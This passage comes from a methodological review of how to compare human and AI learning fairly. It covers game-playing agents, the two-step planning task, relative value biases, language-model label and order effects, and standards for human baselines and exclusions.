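| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
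| All these kinds of visual knowledge masked together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 people did, which suggests people had been working out the goal from the pictures. But broader knowledge mattered more than knowing what a key is for. Hiding which blocks were objects, or making similar things look different, slowed people down more than hiding what the objects were.

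The main game was too hard for the reinforcement-learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game, with an extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. Hiding the objects' meaning, the objects themselves or the walkable surfaces did not significantly affect its performance. It needed nearly twice as many steps when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. Its network applied the same visual filters across the whole screen, which amounts to assuming that things that look alike are alike, so even this "blank" agent had some built-in knowledge.

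The smaller game also gives a rough estimate of how much the pictures helped people. Forty people finished it in about 3,000 key presses, and another forty needed about 6,500 when its textures gave no clues. The agent needed about 4 million with either version. Redrawing the game cut people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. People in the second group still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals.

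The 20-minute average for the hardest version probably understates its difficulty, because it leaves out the many people who gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay. The agent's averages also cover only successful runs. On the other hand, redrawing a game can mislead people as well as deprive them of information. In a later experiment, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Human-level but not human-like*, found that people finished a game much faster when they could see only their own position than when the picture contradicted their expectations, so some of the slowdown came from false clues. A version with a blank screen would help to separate the effect of false clues from that of missing information.

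Prior knowledge can also hurt people's performance. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a princess in plain view and rewards hidden in empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

In the 2017 Atari study, some people played Frostbite with the birds, fish and other creatures blurred. They averaged 417 points in their first game, compared with 356 for those who saw the normal picture. The difference was not significant, and the study concluded that knowing what the creatures were mattered little. This seems to contradict the result with plain blocks, but the scores varied so much that they are also compatible with blurring having cut the average by more than half. The blur also left the ice, water and igloos recognisable, so it hid much less than Dubey and colleagues'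 blocks did.

Other people in the same study read the game's original manual first and averaged 1,848 points in their first game. A third group watched a competent player on video for less than a minute and a half and averaged 1,144. Players normally needed about five minutes of play to reach around 1,000 points, so anything a researcher tells or shows people beforehand should count as part of their training.

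### An agent with built-in theories

If general knowledge of objects and goals explains why people learn so fast, an agent with that knowledge should learn fast too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built one called EMPA. It works in a cycle:

1. EMPA considers possible descriptions of the game, which state how each kind of object moves, what happens when two objects touch, and what wins or loses. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ such descriptions.
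2. It updates the probability of each description θ by Bayes' rule, p(θ | observations, actions) ∝ p(observations | θ, actions) × p(θ), starting with all of them equally likely.
3. It sets itself two sorts of goal: winning, and bringing together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch.
4. It simulates possible moves under the most probable description, follows a promising plan and observes the result.

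The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 small games of four to six levels. Twenty people played each game. Objects appeared as plain coloured squares, so neither people nor programs could tell a key from a monster by sight. The table shows how far EMPA and DDQN got on four of the games. DDQN had a million steps on each game.

| Game | EMPA | DDQN |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | All levels within 1,000 steps | Two levels in 250,000 steps, then no more |
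| Zelda | All levels within 500 | Four levels in 100,000, never the fifth |
| Zelda with three keys | All levels within 2,000 | Third level at 800,000, then no further |
| Butterflies | All levels within 1,000 | Four levels in 20,000 at best, never the fifth |

People's learning curves were close to EMPA's. On Bait, EMPA matched the median person, and on Butterflies it matched the best. Across all 90 games, the researchers scored learning efficiency as

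κ = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps to completion)

EMPA's κ was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. DDQN's κ was more than 100 times lower than people's on 67 games and more than 10,000 times lower on 22. These factors are not ratios of speed, because κ counts completed levels twice. A player who completes half as many levels in the same number of steps gets a quarter of the score.

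Much of the gap comes from exploration. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, while DDQN was still acting at random at that point. When the researchers replaced EMPA's directed exploration with mostly random moves, the agent failed badly on games that require a sequence of events, such as fetching a key before opening a door.

However, EMPA had a large advantage because it received a list of objects and positions instead of a picture, and its possible descriptions of a game were in the same language the games were written in. The result is good evidence that the right knowledge is enough to learn such games at human speed, but it doesn't show that people have the same knowledge, or where theirs comes from. Later work relies less on a fixed set of rules. TheoryCoder, the agent in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), uses a language model to write its theory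 of the game as a Python program. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) presents a successor that also learns its own high-level concepts.

### Twenty games against thousands

A board game shows the same contrast in strategy. In Dots and Boxes, players take turns drawing lines between dots, and whoever completes a box scores a point and moves again. Davis (2022), in *Investigating Comparisons Between Human Learning and Machine Learning*, had 62 people each play 20 games on a nine-box board against a simple trained program that took any box it could.

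Davis also trained two identical deep networks. The first played only that opponent. The second started against a random player, moved on to the same opponent after about 9,000 games, and finished against a copy of itself. The table shows how many people reached each level of strategy and how many games the networks needed.

| Strategy | People, out of 62 | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
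| Take any available box | 62 | 13,000 games | 4,000 games |
| Also avoid giving boxes away | 57 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Also give up a short chain of boxes to gain a long one | 37 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Also leave the last two boxes of a chain as bait | 9 | 28,000 | 27,000 |

Most people reached the first two levels within five games. Only nine people reached the last level, which both networks eventually mastered. A study would therefore favour people if it stopped after five games and the networks if it reported only final strategy. People might have advanced further with more games, or, as Davis suggests, they may have settled for a strategy that won often enough.

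The figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. A person had to show a strategy in three games in a row, while a network had to show it in all 20 games of a sample. Davis tested the networks only once every 1,000 games. People had also read the rules and had probably played similar games.

Davis argues that earlier learning helped the second network much as experience helps people. Its lead was 9,000 games at the first level but only 1,000 at the last. The experiment can't establish whether the prior learning itself produced the lead, because it used only one network per training method and different opponents along the way.

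### What agents achieved in 2025 and 2026

DDQN and the Dots and Boxes networks are now mainly of historical interest. BBF, from 2023, is a well-known example of a more efficient agent that still learns each game from scratch. DQN updates its network once every four steps, while BBF works best with eight updates per step, so it learns far more from the same amount of play. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists BBF as beating the human reference score on 12 of the 26 games in Atari 100K. BBF had about two hours of play per game, roughly the same as DeepMind's tester.

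On the usual scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference, BBF's mean score was 2.25 and its median 0.92. A few games on which agents do extremely well raise the mean. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) that the benchmark also leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory. Scores also depend on which humans set the reference. On the game Bank Heist, Blüml and colleagues found that novices averaged 269 points, compared with an expert reference of 753, so an agent that scored 1 against the expert would score 2.9 against the novices.

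More computation can make up for limited experience, but only if the algorithm uses it well. Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five BBF networks and, with the same number of game steps, raised the average over the middle half of scores from 0.84 to 0.96, using about eight times the computation. A single network of similar total size used 14 times the computation and scored only 0.72.

Botos and colleagues gave eight pretrained reasoning models games of the kind EMPA had played, with the objects identified only by colour, and compared them with 32 people. They measured how much each system's distribution of steps to a first win differed from people's, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means identical. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 0.28 and EMPA 0.49, while DDQN and the newer EfficientZero V2, which both trained on the games, scored above 3. The reasoning models had received general hints about such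 games, and the researchers could not control for what the models had learned in pretraining.

Chollet (2026) reported that in March, leading models scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. By September, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Networks that start from nothing need thousands of times more new experience than people, but this is no longer true of AI in general. The ARC-AGI-3 result supports this conclusion for experience in the game but not for computation, since one evaluation at the setting used cost $17,332.

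Training on a specific game still helps when fast action matters. *AtariBench* (2026) describes 30-second tests on 16 Atari games. Agents trained on each game beat all the pretrained models on 14 of them.

### Reporting the learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against experience, so readers can compare people and agents after any amount of practice. On Bait, DDQN won the first level as fast as people did but then fell hundreds of thousands of steps behind, a gap that a single measurement at the first level would not have shown.

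The choice of summary can change which of two agents looks better. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compares a new agent, Wayfarer, with DreamerV3 over 200 million frames. When the agents were scored on the whole area under the learning curve instead of the last 10% of training, Wayfarer did better relative to DreamerV3, matching or beating it on every measure.

When learning curves compare people with agents, the horizontal axis should start at each player's first contact with the task, including any warm-up. Botos and colleagues did this for EfficientZero V2 by adding its practice levels to its step count. A logarithmic axis can show both 15 minutes and 926 hours. People and agents should be scored the same way, by either their average or their best score so far. The plot should show individual curves beside the average, because the average rises smoothly when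 people each improve suddenly but at different times. If the task changes partway, the report should state how much practice each player had before the change.

The curve also has to include players who never succeed. DeepSeek V4-Pro's step counts to a first win looked very similar to people's, but that measure covers only levels a player won. The model won at most 55% of its levels, while people won 75% of theirs with a limit of one minute per level. Botos and colleagues therefore also plotted the average level reached against steps taken. In that plot, players who get stuck still count and lower the average.

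## Instructions, order of tasks and other effects of context

Two people with equal practice can play the same task differently because one of them read a better explanation or did something else first. A change in behaviour without a change in task structure is called a context effect. These effects complicate comparisons because people and agents rarely meet a task under the same conditions. A person reads instructions, hopes for a bonus and gets tired, while most agents do none of these things. Researchers should remove context effects that are noise, but some are part of how a player adapts, and removing those can eliminate the behaviour being studied.

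### Instructions and the two-step task

Some of the clearest evidence about instructions comes from the two-step task, which researchers use to find out whether a player plans or just repeats what worked. The player first chooses left or right. Left leads to a blue room 70% of the time and a red room 30% of the time, and these odds are reversed for right. In the room, the player makes a second choice that may bring a reward, and the probability of reward for each option changes slowly over time.

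Suppose a player chooses left, which usually leads to the blue room, but lands in the red room and wins. A model-free player tends to choose left again because it strengthens whatever it did before a reward. A model-based player uses its knowledge of where each choice leads, so it tends to choose right, which usually leads to the red room. If each choice leads to its usual room with probability 0.7, and the player now values the red room at 0.7 and the blue room at 0.4, then right is worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61 and left is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49.

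Researchers usually describe a person's choices as a mixture of the two:

Q = w × Q_model-based + (1 − w) × Q_model-free

A weight w of 1 means pure planning and 0 means none. Most studies had found a mixture in healthy adults, but in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argued that confusion about the task could produce the same result. They replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story. In one version, the player is a musician who travels by magic carpet to play for genies on two mountains, and the story explains why a carpet sometimes lands on the wrong mountain.

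Feher da Silva and Hare's earlier poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), reports the median weight, w, for each version of the task. With the usual instructions, it was 0.39 among 17 people in the original experiment and 0.27 among 206 people in a later one. With the two story versions, which 45 people played, it was 0.76 and 0.79. In a blog post with almost the same title, they recall that they had expected the story to reduce confusion, but not to eliminate the evidence of model-free learning.

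They also simulated players who always planned but misunderstood the task. One type believed that a certain first choice was unlucky and halved the value of whatever followed. The standard analysis classified these players as partly model-free. A low w can therefore mean that a person planned with the wrong model. Feher da Silva and Hare show in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) that small changes to the design can also alter the pattern each strategy produces.

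The evidence that good instructions remove model-free influence altogether is weaker. The high weights came from small groups, which the researchers compared with people in other experiments. When 59 more people did the task with the carpet story, their choices again looked like a mixture, even without those who had failed questions about the task.

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of information more directly in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*. They gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified two-step task without explaining how it worked. By the third session of 300 trials, only ten showed clear signs of planning. Before a fourth session, the researchers explained the task to 41 of the others, and 21 of them began to plan. Only one of the 16 volunteers in the control group, who had the same extra practice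 but no explanation, began to plan.

Even in the first session, people pressed the next key faster after a usual transition than after a rare one (399 against 514 milliseconds), so they had learned something about where their choices led before they used that knowledge to choose. The researchers also fitted three planning models based on mistaken beliefs to the early choices, and all three fitted worse than the standard models. This is evidence against confused planning in this experiment, though people may have held other mistaken beliefs.

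People can also change strategy without being told to. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the task in which each trial offers one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. A planner who finds treasure on the red planet will favour the red-bound ship in either pair, while a model-free player will favour only the ship it took. For 125 trials, one group of students usually saw the same pair twice in a row, and another group usually saw the pairs alternate. Both groups then played an identical test phase, in which the pair repeated on half the trials.

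In that test phase, the average w was 0.79 after frequent alternation and 0.67 after frequent repetition. The difference makes sense, because knowing that the pairs share planets helps most when the pair has just changed. But the evidence is moderate, because the result depends on the fitted model. A direct analysis of when the 140 students stayed with a planet or switched found no reliable difference between the groups.

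It is reasonable to treat misunderstanding as noise, because a person who has misread the rules is playing a different game, while an agent's code implements the task exactly. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, a later study that used the carpet story, included a seven-question quiz and 25 practice trials to check understanding. But people can also use an explanation to skip hundreds of trials of learning, and a study of how they adapt in ordinary life should let them do so.

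Comparing humans with agents is difficult when only one group gets the instructions. If people are told that a first choice usually leads to a certain room and a network has to discover it, the study compares instruction with experience. To make the comparison fairer, researchers can give a language model the same text or build the transition probabilities into a planning agent. They can also test some people without instructions, though many of them will probably look much less capable.

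### How neighbouring options change an option's value

The set of options on offer can affect what a player learns about each option, even when the option's reward stays the same. People tend to learn how good an option is compared with the others shown alongside it, which researchers call relative valuation. This can lead to poor choices when the options appear in new combinations.

Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, tested outcome context-dependence in 561 people from 11 countries, using a design from earlier work by Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri. The task showed symbols in fixed pairs of two types. After each choice, people saw the outcomes of both options.

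| Option | Paired with | Possible reward | Average reward | Value on its pair's own scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 10 points, 75% of the time | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| B | A | 10 points, 25% of the time | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| C | D | 1 point, 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | C | 1 point, 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last column divides each reward by the largest one in the pair. On that scale, C is as good as A and better than B, although B's actual reward is more than three times C's. When the researchers later offered B against C without feedback, only 33% of choices went to B. When they offered A against C, 56% went to A, although its reward is ten times C's.

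A player can make this mistake even if its learned values depend mostly on the real amounts. Suppose the learned value of each option gives weight ω to its relative value and 1 − ω to its absolute value, measured as a share of 10 points. B is then worth 0.25 whatever the weight, and C is worth 0.075 + 0.675ω. C, the worse option, overtakes B once ω exceeds about 0.26, when the absolute value still has roughly three-quarters of the weight.

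Some people might have chosen C because they preferred a likely small reward to an unlikely large one. To check, the researchers described the same choice in words, stating the odds and amounts. People then chose B about 60% of the time, so dislike of risk can't explain the result. Choices differed between countries when the options were described, but there was no clear difference between countries in choices between B and C after learning.

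Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes that people feel an extra internal reward for getting the better available outcome, instead of rescaling every payment. In one comparison, this account fitted people's behavior only slightly better than rescaling did. The effect can weaken with repeated choices. According to *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, about 65% of people at first preferred one of two equally valuable options because it had compared better with the option it was previously paired with, but over four choices the preference was no longer statistically significant.

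Language models show the same bias. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reported it in two models on one task, and *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) extended the test to four models and five tasks. In one version with two pairs of options, GPT-4 had to choose between the worse option of one pair, which averaged $21, and the better option of the other, which averaged $18. It chose the $21 option in only one of 57 runs.

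Forgetting can't explain this, because the prompt listed every earlier payment. But the models had to answer without explaining their choice, and in the 2024 experiment, asking for payoff estimates first almost eliminated the bias. All four models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

Hayes and colleagues also added explicit comparisons between the options in each round to the prompt's record of past payments. Across all the tasks, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.5% while the models were learning the original pairs, but fell from 77.1% to 73.4% in the later test, which mixed the options. Whether the added comparisons made the models look like better or worse learners therefore depended on which phase the researcher reported.

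That trade-off is also the best argument for treating relative valuation as adaptive. People in the 11-country experiment chose the better option about 80% of the time whether the average difference within a pair was 5 points or half a point. A softmax agent that used the real amounts, with β at 1, would choose the better option 99% of the time when the difference was 5 points and 62% when it was half a point. Putting each pair on its own scale makes small differences easier to learn, and does no harm as long as the options stay in their original pairs.

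The bias hurts performance when a task requires the player to reuse what it has learned in new combinations. But the test phase gave no feedback, so it doesn't show how quickly people would have corrected the mistake. A study of recovery from a reversal should keep the pairs fixed and the reward sizes equal. A study of transfer should mix the options and compare choices before and after feedback.

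### Order, session length, fatigue and pay

An earlier task can also affect a later one. In Held and colleagues' experiment, both groups faced the same test phase, but their strategies differed depending on what came before it. In the walking experiment described earlier, the order of the two setups changed how often people repeated a choice. When tasks come in a fixed order, as in Blüml and colleagues' Atari study, it is hard to separate the effect of a task from the effect of its position.

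Studies usually control for task order by having half the players do the two tasks in one order and half in the other. Averaging over both orders removes the effect of general improvement with practice, but it doesn't remove carry-over that is stronger from one task to the other than in reverse. Comparing only each player's first task removes that too, but discards half the data. People and the agent should be treated alike, so if the agent's memory is wiped between tasks, people should be compared on their first task. If the agent keeps a record, both it and the people can carry lessons forward, which may be what a study of adaptation is meant to measure.

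The length of a study can also change its conclusion. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues found no significant sign of planning in the first 300 trials without instructions, but by the third session 15% of people showed signs of it. If the researchers had stopped after those 300 trials, they would have concluded that uninstructed people don't plan at all on this task.

Longer sessions bring fatigue, which is hard to distinguish from practice because both build up over time. The 16 people who received no explanation showed no significant change between their third and fourth sessions. A large overall decline is therefore unlikely, but with so few people a moderate one could have gone unnoticed, or practice could have offset the effect of fatigue. A better test would give half the players a rest before the rewards change. Rest should relieve fatigue while preserving most of the benefit of practice,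 so if only the rested players recover quickly, fatigue probably slowed the others.

Fatigue is noise when the claim is about how well people can learn, but it should count in the result when the claim is about who performs better over a full working day, because an agent that doesn't tire has a real advantage.

Pay raises a similar problem. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original two-step task offered little incentive to plan. Part of the reason is that neither first choice reliably leads to the better room. In the arithmetic above, the two rooms differed in value by 0.3, but the first choices differed by only 0.12. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes a redesigned version played by 199 people, while another 207 played a version with the original structure. In the spaceship task, which comes from this line of work, the ships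 always reach their planets, so the full difference in value carries over to the first choice.

The incentive to plan can still be small. Held and colleagues simulated 500 players in each of their two conditions. Where the pairs usually alternated, the weight on planning correlated with total reward at 0.17, so it explained about 3% of the variance in reward. Where the pairs usually repeated, the correlation was close to zero. The students received course credit and no bonus for points, so they had little material reason to make the effort.

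People behave sensibly when they skip planning that would earn them almost nothing. An agent trained only on points has no comparable reason to save effort, so the comparison partly measures how much people care about the points. Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can simulate what each strategy would earn and redesign the task if the difference is tiny. The researcher can also test people at two levels of pay. If higher pay closes the gap with the agent, the original gap did not reflect a limit on what people can do.

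People can also save effort by hurrying. To test whether this kept them from planning, Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues made 20 more people wait a second before each response. Only three showed clear signs of planning by the third session, so a wish to finish quickly was probably not the main reason the earlier participants hadn't planned.

### Wording and familiarity in language models

A bandit algorithm like UCB receives only numbers, so an option's name can't affect it, but a language model also receives the name. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose between options that were always worth 75, 50 and 25 points, and changed only the options' names. The table shows the models' regret in the plainest version of the task, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

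| Labels | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Highest" on the best option, "Lowest" on the worst | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Random strings of letters and digits | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| "Highest" on the worst option, "Lowest" on the best | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

UCB's regret was 0.15 throughout, and random choice would give 0.5. With misleading labels, two of the models did far worse than chance, even though trying each option once reveals the answer. The labels affected Gemini much less, but its regret reached 0.56 in a clothing task where general knowledge suggested the wrong item. Each figure comes from only ten runs, enough to establish the largest differences but not the small ones.

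The models also explored considerably more when 100 points were subtracted from every reward, which made the rewards negative but left the differences between the options unchanged. A researcher who switches from gains to losses partway through a session could mistake this increase in exploration for fast adaptation.

Austin and colleagues tried to correct the bias by warning the models that the labels might be misleading. The warning alone had a small, inconsistent effect. Adding an instruction to explore worked better, but it gave the models part of the strategy the task was supposed to test, and it usually increased regret when the labels were helpful. Using random strings as labels is a cleaner control because it leaves the instructions unchanged.

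Meaningful names can carry useful information, so removing them doesn't always make a comparison fairer. In most real settings, something called "Highest" probably is the highest, and a player that uses the name needs fewer trials. People use pictures in the same way, as Dubey and colleagues' players did when they headed for the princess. Austin and colleagues point out that such knowledge may be the reason for using a language model. They tested no people, so their results can't show that people would have ignored the labels. A study of learning from rewards should use meaningless names for both kinds of player, while a study of practical performance should keep realistic names and include some that mislead.

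Models also respond to the order in which a prompt lists the options, which is harder to justify as a use of relevant information. In the two-option experiment by Wang and colleagues, the models almost always chose the first-listed option on the first trial. When that option was also the better one, this bias led them to settle on it sooner, which could be mistaken for fast learning. Hayes and colleagues estimated the same bias in their four models. Their average estimate implies that a model that valued two options equally would choose the first-listed one about 76% of the time.

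Shuffling the list of options stops position bias from systematically favouring one option, but each choice may still depend partly on position. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports that shuffling reduced the bias in a card-deck task but did not remove it. It also reports that agents whose prompts had induced anger adapted more weakly when the situation was ambiguous, so a remark unrelated to the rules can affect the result.

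A model may reproduce the result of a classic study because its training data described what people did. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this with the conformity experiment in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the material was either the textbook lines or invented strings of symbols. The model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group 83% of the time with the textbook lines and 39% with the invented strings.

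Two Llama models almost never conformed in any of these conditions, so the effect does not hold for all models. Bose also notes that telling a model it is in a conformity experiment may work as an instruction to conform. Either way, a researcher who tested only the named version would have concluded that gpt-oss-120B shared a human tendency that disappeared in the unnamed version.

*CogGym* (2026) gives some reason not to exaggerate the problem. It showed models the materials of published experiments and asked for the title of the paper. Proprietary models gave the exact title 3.26% of the time and open-weight models 0.11%. Recognising the source didn't seem to affect how closely a model's answers matched people's. However, naming a paper is a demanding test, and a model could know that rewards in a two-button experiment tend to reverse without being able to name any study.

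The same project checked whether its versions of the experiments had changed the results. It repeated 15 of them with 521 new people. Their average answers matched the original human data better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did (a mean R² of 0.84 against 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match). Without the new human data, a reader could have blamed the model's poorer match on the project's versions of the experiments.

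Knowledge of an experiment can be legitimate if the claim is about what a model can do with everything it has learned. People who have taken part in many psychology experiments may also expect a reversal. But this knowledge is a confound if the claim is that the model discovers changes from feedback, and Bose's design offers a way to test for it. A researcher could present a reversal task both under its usual name and as an unnamed problem with invented content, and include some sessions in which the rewards never change. If a model switches in those sessions when a reversal would usually come, it is following its expectations of the experiment rather than the rewards.

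## Choosing the players and testing the difference

After matching the task, interface, practice and context, a researcher still has to decide who plays. The human results generalize to people like those who took part, and the agent's results generalize across whatever factors the researcher varied between runs.

### Whom the human players stand for

Novices are the right sample for a claim about how people adapt to a new task, and experts for a claim about how well people can perform it. The choice can change an agent's score almost threefold, as it did in Bank Heist.

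Paid online workers are easy to recruit in large numbers, but they are unusual novices. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* (Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people played a 75/25 reversal task twice, about 12 days apart. The final sample was 150 people, nearly all living in the United Kingdom, who had completed an average of 511 earlier jobs on the recruitment website. Some had probably done a reversal task before, so researchers should ask such people about their experience before calling them novices.

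*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) says that members of the research team should not take part, because they have fixed ideas about how to do the task. It also points out that one claim that a program beat people at classifying images relied on a human score from one person.

### What fifty runs of an agent amount to

The sample on the agent side can be runs of one algorithm with different random seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices), repeated runs of one trained model, or different models.

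In the 80/20 reversal, the simple value learner recovered after about 16 trials with a learning rate of 0.1 and about 5 with 0.3. Suppose 25 people learn at 0.1 and 25 at 0.3, while an agent runs with 50 seeds, all at 0.1. Suppose also that, at either rate, chance makes recovery times vary with a standard deviation of 3 trials.

| | 50 people | 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average trials to recover | 10.5 | 16 |
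| Standard deviation, one reversal each | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation, average of ten reversals each | 5.6 | 0.9 |

The seeds differ only by luck, which averages out over more reversals, but people still differ because they learn at different rates. With ten reversals each, people recover 5.5 trials sooner than the algorithm, with a standard error of √(5.6²/50 + 0.9²/50) = 0.8. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the people, so running 5,000 seeds would hardly reduce it. The result is good evidence that people beat this algorithm at this setting, but no evidence that they beat value learners in general, because one with a learning rate of 0.3 would recover in 5 trials.

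For a deep network, the seed also sets the starting weights, so trained copies can differ permanently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a language model was retrained with only the seed changed, the results varied about twice as much as papers' usual error bars would suggest. Repeating only part of a process can hide even more variation. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports on a search that used a language model to solve 120 problems. The number solved had a standard deviation of 0.19 over four repetitions from one saved starting point, but 2.24 over three new starting points. Three starting points are too few for a precise figure, but the difference is more than tenfold.

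Variation across repeated runs of one language model resembles variation among people even less. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model gave the highest possible rating every time to sentences containing "only", even at a setting that many researchers expect to produce human-like variety. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise reports that general-purpose models tend to understate how much people's responses differ. The version of the model also matters, because *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant consistently makes it a worse match for human behaviour.

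A claim about language models in general requires testing several models, and the number of models matters more than the number of runs per model. Suppose five models are run ten times each. The models differ with a standard deviation of 4 trials, and runs of the same model differ with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average across models is √(4²/5 + 1²/50) = 1.8, whereas treating the 50 runs as independent would give about 0.6. Even 1.8 may be too small, since models often share training data and methods.

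### Standards for a human baseline

Cowley and colleagues base their framework on three principles. Researchers should design the test around known differences between people and algorithms, give both the same trials or trials matched for difficulty, and run the human part as psychologists would. Following the third principle means running a pilot, randomizing or balancing the trial order, including attention checks, asking participants how hard the task felt, and measuring how much people vary.

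One experiment compared 134 online workers with an image-recognition network. Each player saw five examples of each of five kinds of object and one example of a sixth, then classified new pictures. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, which kept people from using what they already knew, and blurred reminders reduced how much they had to remember. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

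| Kind of object | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, easy | 94.6 | 92.7 |
| Five examples, hard | 71.9 | 79.6 |
| One example, easy | 95.8 | 54.4 |
| One example, hard | 70.4 | 36.7 |

The network beat people on hard objects with five examples but did far worse with one. Cowley and colleagues attribute the poor one-example result to how the network handled unequal numbers of examples. The network compared each picture with the ones it had stored, and the new kind had one stored picture while every other kind had five. The result is therefore weak evidence about what networks can learn from one example.

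The 95% confidence interval for the human result of 94.6% is 94.3% to 94.8%. This is about the width expected if each of the roughly 25,000 answers came from a different person, which suggests that the calculation ignored who gave which answer. People probably differed in skill, so the real uncertainty is larger. Resampling people, and keeping each person's answers together, accounts for those differences.

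Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They applied it to 115 baselines from evaluations of large pretrained models and concluded that most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy. Many included too few people, or gave people and AI tasks that looked alike but differed in less obvious ways.

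Reports often omit basic details about their human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that work with images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and of those, one gave a time limit for the people and one gave the screen resolution. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, reports should give the number of people, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they could use.

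### People who quit, fail or stop paying attention

In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, 251 people finished the first session and 222 the second. The researchers excluded 25 people for failing checks of attention or effort, and another 58 because they chose no better than chance in at least one session.

Excluding people who performed at chance makes sense in a study of how reliable the measures are, but it can inflate the human result in a comparison with agents. The 150 people who remained chose the better option on 69% of trials in the first session. If the 58 excluded people had chosen it half the time, including them would have lowered the average to about 64%. Some of them may have been trying and failing to follow the reversals, and the comparison should include those failures. Researchers rarely discard an agent's run because it adapted badly, and doing so would remove some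 of Centaur's failures to reverse.

A better rule is to exclude players on evidence other than their score, such as missed trials. Williams and colleagues also ended the task for anyone who missed five trials in a row or more than 5% of all trials. If a study excludes low scorers, it should apply the same threshold to agents and report the results with and without the exclusions.

A summary of recovery times should also include players who never reach the criterion. Suppose three people recover after 4, 6 and 8 trials, and two have not recovered when the task ends after 40. The average for the three who recovered is 6. Counting the other two as 40 raises the average to 19.6, but that figure depends mostly on when the researcher stopped the task. The median of all five is 8, however long the other two would have taken. A curve showing the share of players who have recovered by each trial also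 includes everyone.

Dropouts are harder to include. If someone leaves at trial 12, the researcher knows only that they had not recovered by then. Standard methods for such data assume that people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay, but people often quit because they are failing. Researchers should therefore report the number of dropouts on each version of the task beside the result.

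### Typical players, best players and repeatable measures

The best human score partly reflects luck. In the 80-trial button task, where luck has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, the luckiest of 50 equally skilled players can expect to score about 8 points above the average. The same is true of the best of 50 seeds. A researcher who wants to compare the best players should pick them in one session and score them in another.

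A comparison should normally use the same summary statistic for humans and agents. Comparing the median person with an agent's best run, or the best person with an agent's median run, can by itself create a gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify summarizing human performance with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model.

Some measures of adaptation also change a great deal when the same person plays again. Williams and colleagues estimated each measure's reliability, the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between people. A reliability below 0.4 counts as poor. Staying after a loss had good to excellent reliability. Perseveration, which they defined as choosing the worse option after two losses following a reversal, had poor to fair reliability, perhaps because nine reversals give few chances to observe it. Fitted learning parameters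 had good to excellent reliability when the researchers used information from the whole group to fit them, and poor reliability when they fitted each person separately by the simplest method.

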